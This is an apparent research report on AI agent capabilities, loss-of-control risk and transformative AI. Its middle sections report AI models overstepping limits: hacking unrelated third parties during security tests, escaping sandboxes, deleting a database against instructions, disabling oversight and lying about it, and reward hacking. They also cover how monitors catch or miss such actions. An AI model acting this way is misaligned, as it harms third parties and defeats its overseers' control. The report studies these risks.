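METR's estimates have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives them as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50 percent point to locate it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. With few failures, the curve could cross 50 percent almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks.

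METR had already moved to a larger set of tasks in January, but acknowledged that it still contained relatively few that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

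Faisal also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months, or growth of a little over threefold a year.

Models did much worse on the new tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither weakness would have shown up in tasks that a program can mark.

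### What a time horizon leaves out

A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work without supervision. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model can't reach a long horizon by repeating a short task, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

A model with a 50 percent success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which kinds of task a model handles well can therefore get much better reliability than 50 percent, but the model may be useless to people who work mostly on the kinds it fails.

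The professionals METR timed were also new to each task, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. This probably makes the horizons too long. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed very few people and drew them from its own circles. That weakens the absolute values more than the trend, because if every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same.

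His other objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR admits. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and involve no other people or agents. Few penalise mistakes or require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

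There is now some evidence of how large this effect is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50 percent at a little over two hours and 80 percent at about 16 minutes. The curve rests on only two points, and the task lengths are OpenAI's estimates of how long people would take. Even so, the working week that METR's tasks indicate is about 18 times as long as the curve's 50 percent point.

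Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap has been growing. He has a good case that the forecasts are too high, but it is less clear that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's own success rates on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI's average also combines very different results. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon for "research" would therefore mislead anyone deciding which of these jobs to give to agents.

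### What people use agents for

We can't infer what people let agents do from what agents are able to do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 "tools" published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool in this sense is narrower than a "powerful tool". It is a single function that an agent can call, such as sending an email or searching a database. All the tools in the study used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

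Programming and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the published tools, and servers that mainly offered such tools accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18 percent of the tools.

Stein also sorted the tools by whether they only read information, help to analyse it, or change things, for instance by editing files or moving money. The last group, which he calls action tools, grew from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months. Most of the growth came from software that lets an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, by contrast, the tools could process images but not prescribe drugs.

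These figures count downloads, and a developer may install a tool and never use it. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every function in the package, and he thinks the data may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. Software developers are probably overrepresented, although IT still made up 80 percent of uses on a platform that counted them directly. The broad shift towards action seems secure, but the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on heavily.

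Most companies let their agents take only a few steps without human intervention. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68 percent typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. AI companies themselves are at the other extreme. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, about twice as much as a month earlier.

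### Do tools turn into agents?

People were arguing about whether AI would remain a tool controlled by its users long before there were useful agents. In 2012 Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would also drive the route. Since the calculation is the same, Karnofsky thought that people could have the benefits of very intelligent software without letting it act. The software could also display the likely consequences of its plan and some alternatives, and let people choose.

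Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. He argued that Google Maps is safe largely because everybody knows what a good route is and can understand the answer. But if people ask for a plan to cure a disease, the plan might have ten thousand steps that no scientist can follow. The system then has to choose which consequences to mention, which requires a good model of what people care about. If it gets this wrong, people may carry out a disastrous plan themselves, because leaving the last step to a person protects them only as far as that person can judge the plan.

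In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, expected agents to displace tools even if tools are safer. First, a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act without approval would outcompete one that doesn't. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, run an experiment to settle a question, and learn from the result, while a tool can use only what people give it.

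Eric Drexler defended a position closer to Karnofsky's in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He agreed that AI would become extremely capable and automate even the development of AI, but he didn't think this required a single system with lasting goals. People could get the same results from many services, each with a limited task, a budget and an end point. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another test them and a third look for flaws in the tests. Some services could act as agents within their limits, and a service for building new services would let the collection grow.

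Drexler and Gwern therefore disagree mainly about how much keeping tasks bounded reduces performance. If a collection of services is nearly as good as one agent that carries a project from start to finish, competition won't force anyone to give up the limits, but it may if every handover between services wastes time and loses information. Even if there is pressure to build agents, Toner allows that very autonomous systems may turn out not to be feasible, or that people may decide not to build them.

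The spread of agents since 2025 supports Gwern's economic argument, at least for software. Developers chose to let models edit files, run programs and operate browsers even though tools that only answered questions were available, cheap and improving. They did so while the agents made many mistakes, which suggests that agents don't have to be very reliable for people to find them worth using.

His argument about intelligence also has some support. Newsroom America notes that much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Such training makes it harder to leave out the last step the way Karnofsky imagined. A company that wants a model to give excellent programming advice may now train it by having it write and run programs. The finished model can then act as well as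 advise, though permission again determines whether it does.

Drexler was right about other things. Most of today's agents receive a task, finish it and stop, and the servers Stein studied look much like the services Drexler described. By February 2026, 62 percent of new servers showed signs that an AI had helped to write them, which is an early version of services that build services. But general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. These tools put much weaker limits on what an agent can do than a service that only checks bridge designs.

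We can't infer much from this about fields in which mistakes are expensive. Software suits agents unusually well, because tests can catch many errors and a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. Evidence against Gwern's argument would be a field in which agents could do the work, were legal and were cheaper than people, but companies kept using tools. ExxonMobil's AI adviser for oil field engineers looks like a small example, since it could do more than it is allowed to. But Zheng and colleagues say that the company built it so that individual tasks can move up to A3 as the checks on them improve.

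## How autonomy creates a risk of losing control

An agent that can act without approval can do things that nobody would have approved. Usually somebody notices, stops it and repairs the damage. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where people can't do this, or could do so only with extreme effort or losses. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all early figures in computing, raised the possibility of losing control decades before such agents existed.

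### Malfunction, misuse and loss of control

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The agent malfunctioned, but people could easily regain control. If a criminal had ordered the deletion, it would have been misuse, with the agent under the wrong person's control throughout. It would have been loss of control only if the agent had carried on and nobody, including the company and the criminal, could have stopped it without unacceptable sacrifices.

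The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, to include any case where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that the deleted database incident arguably meets this definition. People who agree on the facts of a case can therefore disagree about whether anyone lost control if they use different definitions.

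People can also lose control without any system resisting. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can check those decisions effectively. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, observe that AI systems need not plot for influence if people give it to them freely. In active loss of control, the system's own actions undermine oversight. Most of the experiments concern the active kind.

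### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues read 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They compared these twelve on severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), then proposed three degrees of loss of control. The examples in the table are illustrations.

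| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, relatively easy to contain | An agent deletes a database, and staff restore it from a backup |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Copies of an agent disrupt a country's power supply for weeks before engineers remove them |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | Humanity becomes extinct |

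The line between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion in damage. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Damage in the twelve scenarios ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the scenarios ended in extinction.

The scale measures persistence poorly. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for it, so they used the estimated cost for both measures. An agent that did little damage but that nobody could ever remove from the internet would therefore count as only a deviation, although it would be a loss of control under the definition Bengio and colleagues used in 2026.

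### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a loss of control can be set out like this:

1. Some AI systems will have the abilities needed to escape human control.
2. Some of those systems will tend to use these abilities against their operators' wishes.
3. People will deploy them where they have the opportunity.
4. People will not be able to regain control in time.

The first three correspond to capabilities, propensity and deployment environment, the factors that Bengio and colleagues discuss. The fourth separates a loss of control from a serious accident.

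All four premises must be true of the same system at the same time, so small differences of opinion about each one can lead to very different conclusions. Someone who gives the first premise a 50 percent chance, and each later one 50 percent if those before it hold, arrives at about 6 percent for the conclusion, while someone who says 80 percent each time arrives at 41 percent. This may partly explain why some experts dismiss the risk and others consider it urgent. Even someone who arrives at 6 percent might find the risk intolerable, because the worst outcome is extinction.

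### Whether AI systems have the abilities

The relevant abilities of an AI system include carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, recognising when it is being tested, and making working copies of itself on other machines. Bengio and colleagues define these abilities by what a system does, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

Some experts think that AI systems will never have these abilities to the necessary degree. The evidence available at the start of 2026 gave this view some support. Agents lost track of long tasks, often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles, and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server, but it would be much harder for a model to survive on the open internet while people tried to remove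 it. An escape would also require a system to combine several abilities over a long period, which Bengio and colleagues judged to be beyond the systems of the time.

The usual reply is that these abilities are improving quickly and developers are working hard on most of them because they are useful. A company that wants an agent to complete a month-long project needs it to plan, recover from setbacks and find another way when the first is blocked. By the summer of 2026, Claude models had worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch in tests where they broke into real computer systems, but they hadn't shown that they could keep themselves running against opposition.

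### Whether they would act against their operators

Researchers call a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. This can happen when developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers weren't right more often. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

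An agent that misses a coin is harmless. The worry comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system's goal is, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and avoids interference. The agent cutting a law firm's costs, for example, can't finish the job if somebody switches it off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal could therefore have a reason to resist correction, even if nobody trained it to value its own survival.

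A critic can object that this describes an imaginary machine with one lasting goal, while most real agents finish a task and stop. The critic can add that the alarming laboratory results come from artificial situations. In one study, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs".

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed the quality of evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced a result likely to hold outside the experiment.

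| Property | Judgement of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well through an unintended shortcut) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal from training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because two studies pointed in opposite directions |
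| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not a low probability. It means that studies found signs of the property but had serious limitations. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

The verdict on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, is the least secure of the eight. It is surprising because Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify tests. Uuk and colleagues found it hard to separate a model's knowledge of itself from facts it had memorised, and more generous scoring could have changed the verdict to weakly plausible.

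Uuk and colleagues warn that their review does not refute the theory. It covers models only up to mid-2025, and the dangerous behaviour might appear only in more capable ones. Realistic evidence of the worst properties may also be impossible to get responsibly. A fully realistic test of whether an AI system can spread across the internet, for example, would involve letting it try. This is a fair point, but if researchers would expect weak evidence whether or not the danger is real, finding it can't count in favour of the theory either.

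### Four incidents on the real internet

In 2026, cybersecurity tests of Claude models accidentally reached real systems. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because the outside company that built the exercises had misconfigured them. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September, when it published an assessment of the models' behaviour.

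| Model | What it did | How it dealt with signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
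| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the rest of the context,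 were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards whatever let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

The incidents were more realistic than the laboratory studies, but they support only part of the theory. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the exercise, so there was no sign of a system seeking power or protecting itself. However, the critic's point that agents merely pursue the task they are given is now less reassuring, because these models did just that and still broke into several organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

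It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary work, since Anthropic had told the models to attack something. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. However, it tested models on simulated programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

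In a simulation of the original exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The older Opus 4.6 did so in only 21 percent, so the rate has not fallen steadily from one model to the next. These rates are also poor estimates of what would happen in real use, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did serious harm, it had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake.

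Anthropic could not find a single cause, but one comparison suggests that training matters. The company simulated part of an attack from a separate incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38 percent of runs. Apparently, a model that learns to cheat on training tasks can also become willing to cross more serious boundaries.

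### Whether they get the opportunity

The damage a misaligned agent can do depends on how important the systems around it are, what it can access, and what it is allowed to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to cause harm, while an agent that manages a cloud computing company's servers has many.

People decide what access an agent gets, so this premise looks like the easiest one to make false. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on access and permissions because researchers understand these better than what future models will be able or inclined to do. They recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and asking what else each permission would let the agent do.

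This works only if people get the settings right. In the four incidents, people had decided not to allow internet access, but the models got it anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fifth case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

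Companies that restrict their agents also risk falling behind competitors, as Gwern argued. AI companies are an important example because they use agents to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. For this reason, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risk that agents inside AI companies would operate without permission.

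Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary fault, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely. They consider it highly likely that society would face such a threat at some point. This claim is plausible largely because it has no time limit. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century but less than 10 percent over a decade. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the probability, and someone could accept their argument and still think the next ten years fairly safe.

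### Whether people could recover in time

People can switch off an autonomous system as long as they know that something is wrong and the system is running only on machines they control. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues compare a future AI system to a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, so that shutting down the computer it started on doesn't remove the copies.

People can therefore regain control if they notice the problem and respond before the system puts itself out of reach.

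The incidents suggest that noticing a problem can take a long time. Anthropic did not identify the January 2026 incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no further cases as bad as these. The delay did not lead to a loss of control, because the model was not trying to stay out of reach and probably could not have done so for long. A seven-month delay would be much more serious with a model that could stay out of reach for long.

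Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay, and Anthropic tested several kinds on the records of the first three incidents. Its newest monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. An older system that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents would have stopped 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's own account of its actions misled it. Monitoring helps, but these results come from incidents Anthropic already knew about, involving models that weren't hiding anything.

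### How large the risk was in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. It argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and general misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

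METR was reassured mostly because the first of the four premises was not yet true. Its review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A judgement that models are safe because their abilities are limited can go out of date quickly. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to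 Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. As abilities grow, the case for safety will have to depend more on alignment, restricted access and the ability to recover, the parts that METR found less convincing.

### Why safeguards against misuse are not enough

Most safeguards against misuse target bad users or bad requests. For example, a model refuses to help with a weapon, or a company closes a fraudster's account. These safeguards do little to stop an agent that causes harm while working for an honest person. A landlord might ask an agent to get a leak repaired by Friday, and no filter should refuse that request. If the agent then breaks into the plumber's booking system to move the job up the queue, the harm comes from a step the landlord never asked for and may never see.

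Some tools work against both risks. Anthropic built its cybersecurity filters to stop people from using Claude to attack others, and they would have blocked all three of the main incidents. The instructions described a hacking exercise, which would have triggered the filters, but the filters also flagged more than 40 percent of the models' steps when Anthropic tested them on the actions alone. A filter that examines actions can catch a harmful step whether a person or the model thought of it. But it has to recognise the step as harmful, which is easier with a cyberattack than with misleading financial accounts.

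An agent that always did what its user wanted would pose little risk of escaping that user's control, but it would be very useful to a criminal.

Misuse becomes a loss of control when somebody deliberately releases an agent, tells it to avoid being shut down, and then neither they nor anyone else can stop it. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might release an agent this way because they want to do harm, because they believe humans should have less control over AI, or because they have become attached to an AI system and want to free it from restrictions. Nobody knows how common such motives are.

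An agent doesn't need to develop a misaligned goal if a person gives it one, and an obedient model might be especially likely to pursue it. If that person runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines, they also decide what it can access there. Loss of control then depends only on whether the agent can keep itself running and whether other people can find and stop it. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little to find or stop the agent, so much depends on outsiders such as the companies that rent out computing power. These companies' identity checks were still stopping AI agents when researchers tested them in 2025.

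## Transformative AI: a level defined by effects on the world

Misuse and loss of control are harms that AI systems cause or help people cause. Transformative AI covers any big enough change, good or bad, and either tools or agents could bring it about.

### Why Karnofsky chose effects

Karnofsky's definition requires AI to bring about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He defined it by effects because Open Philanthropy was deciding in 2016 which problems to fund, and it judged a problem partly by how many people it affected and how deeply. It also considered the largest effect a problem might have, even if unlikely. Karnofsky therefore started from the biggest changes in history and asked whether AI could cause another.

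He recognised that "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to individual judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI would qualify if it met at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and people later gave that technology most of the credit for a transition on this scale.
- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers.
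- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs concerns what AI is able to do, so AI could meet it before most employers had bought any. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the broad one too, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. Much of the later argument about transformative AI is about how long people could keep doing most jobs after AI becomes able to do them.

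He expected AGI to qualify too, since a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can would probably meet the condition about jobs.

### Three degrees of transformation

Other people soon used the word much more loosely. In 2018 Deloitte published a report on how AI was transforming finance, and the White House described AI as quickly transforming American life. Neither meant a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone collected such examples in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and proposed three degrees of transformation to replace the single term.

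All three require "practically irreversible" change. A change is practically irreversible if, once it has happened, no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. Electricity qualifies because hospitals and trade now depend on it so heavily that removing it would probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also qualify, because they permanently changed what a great power risks by going to war with another.

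Irreversibility alone can't make a change transformative, since the QWERTY keyboard dates from 1878 and is also nearly impossible to get rid of. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider a change's breadth (how many parts of life it affects) and its extremity (how large it is).

| Degree | What changes | Historical example | How AI might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Cheap mass surveillance, or swarms of armed drones |
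| Transformative | Most important parts of life, usually with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models that let people operate machines by talking to them |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically relevant tasks |

The names can cause confusion because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their "radically transformative AI". Someone who says that transformative AI is a few years away may mean AI with an impact comparable to electricity's, but a listener who has read Karnofsky will hear a much bolder claim. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense.

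Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their time could already be narrowly transformative if people used it more widely. They did not assume that AI would move through the degrees in order. Nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading to broader change, at least directly, and a sudden advance in AI could bring radical change without a smaller change first as a warning.

### What transformative growth would look like

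A numerical threshold would leave less room for judgement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people often quantify Karnofsky's definition as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. World output has been growing by roughly 3 percent a year, so a tenfold acceleration means growth of about 30 percent a year.

The difference is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double at a constant growth rate g:

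doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3 percent, this is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size of the economy after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.8 times as large |
| 7.4% | 9.7 | 4.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 times |

A child born into a world growing at 30 percent would see output rise more than a hundredfold by the age of 18.

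Few forecasters expect this to follow soon after AGI. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a forecast of how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI arrives. In October 2026 the median of 35 forecasters was 7.4 percent, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.4 to 11.6 percent. Growth of 7.4 percent would be about two and a half times today's rate and would double output in under ten years, but it is about a quarter of the 30 percent that the growth version requires.

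If the median is right, AGI will have existed for five years without being transformative by that standard. This seems to conflict with Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would probably be transformative too. The forecasters may have a weaker system in mind than he did, since Metaculus' criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions. Or they may expect very capable AI to take much longer than five years to change the economy.

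The figure is not very stable. An earlier record of the same question, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024), shows that in June 2025 the median of 32 forecasters was 9.4 percent, with a quarter of the forecast above 23 percent. This small group has therefore come to consider explosive growth less likely while AI was improving quickly.

Larger groups on the same site have been more optimistic. On Metaculus, 69 forecasters estimated that world output would first be 25 percent higher than in any earlier year about 3.35 years after AGI. In October 2024, 165 forecasters answering a question by Matthew Barnett gave a 57 percent chance that growth would reach 30 percent in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Growth could be 7 percent in the fifth year and reach 30 percent by the fifteenth if it kept accelerating. A 25 percent jump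 within three and a half years is much harder to reconcile with the 7.4 percent median. The most likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions.

People outside forecasting sites expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group, including the AI companies' employees, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5 percent. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Even when asked to assume that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4 percent, a rate that doubles output in just under 18 years.

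Growth is also an incomplete measure of transformation. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters expected that five years after AGI only about 40 percent of American adults would have jobs, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years. If a third of jobs disappeared, most families would feel their lives had been transformed, whatever the growth rate. AI surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent might satisfy Karnofsky's third condition even if the economy stagnated.

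### Transformation through wide use

Changes this large could happen in two main ways. AI could spread through ordinary workplaces until it does a large part of the world's work, or it could automate research inside a few AI companies, which would then build far more capable systems.

Wide use depends heavily on cost. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, estimates that each year better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given task about threefold. Together, these improvements cut the cost of running the same AI work at least fourfold a year. If the cost falls fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

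If so, today's most expensive AI work would become cheap enough for almost anyone to buy, even if models became no more capable than they are now. A small-town solicitor could afford the amount of AI work that only a leading laboratory can pay for today. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with the factories that turned handmade goods into commodities.

The saving could be smaller than this. The most useful work may require newer models that use much more computation, especially where people compete. If attackers use a stronger model to look for flaws in a bank's software, the bank can't rely on last year's cheap model to find them first. Tasks that still need a person would also become bottlenecks, though that would give companies more reason to automate them. And AI companies may use much of the new computing power for their own research instead of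 selling it to solicitors and banks.

### Transformation through AI research

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It could create a feedback loop in which a company uses its model to write code and run experiments, and some of the experiments reveal better training methods. The company then trains a stronger model, or runs more copies of it on the same chips, and uses it for more of the next round of research.

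Whether the loop accelerates depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before. Suppose AI research doubles some measure of AI performance in 12 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the previous one. The doublings take 12 months, 9 months, a little under 7 months, and so on, and infinitely many of them would take only 48 months in total. This is hyperbolic growth. If every doubling took 12 months, growth would be exponential. If each took longer than the last because good ideas were getting harder to find, progress would slow even though AI was doing the research.

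Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-curve, rising rapidly until obstacles eventually make it level off, but they don't know when that would happen. If the loop stopped after two doublings, the gain would be about what the industry achieves in a good year. Twenty doublings would make AI about a million times better by the same measure.

One obstacle is the work that AI can't yet do. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by

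speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does a quarter of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. If it does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, research becomes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90 percent instantly, research would be only ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining tenth. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones.

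The formula covers only labour. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a large training run can take months no matter how quickly somebody wrote the code. They may also run short of good training data, although Genewein and colleagues think models could produce much of it.

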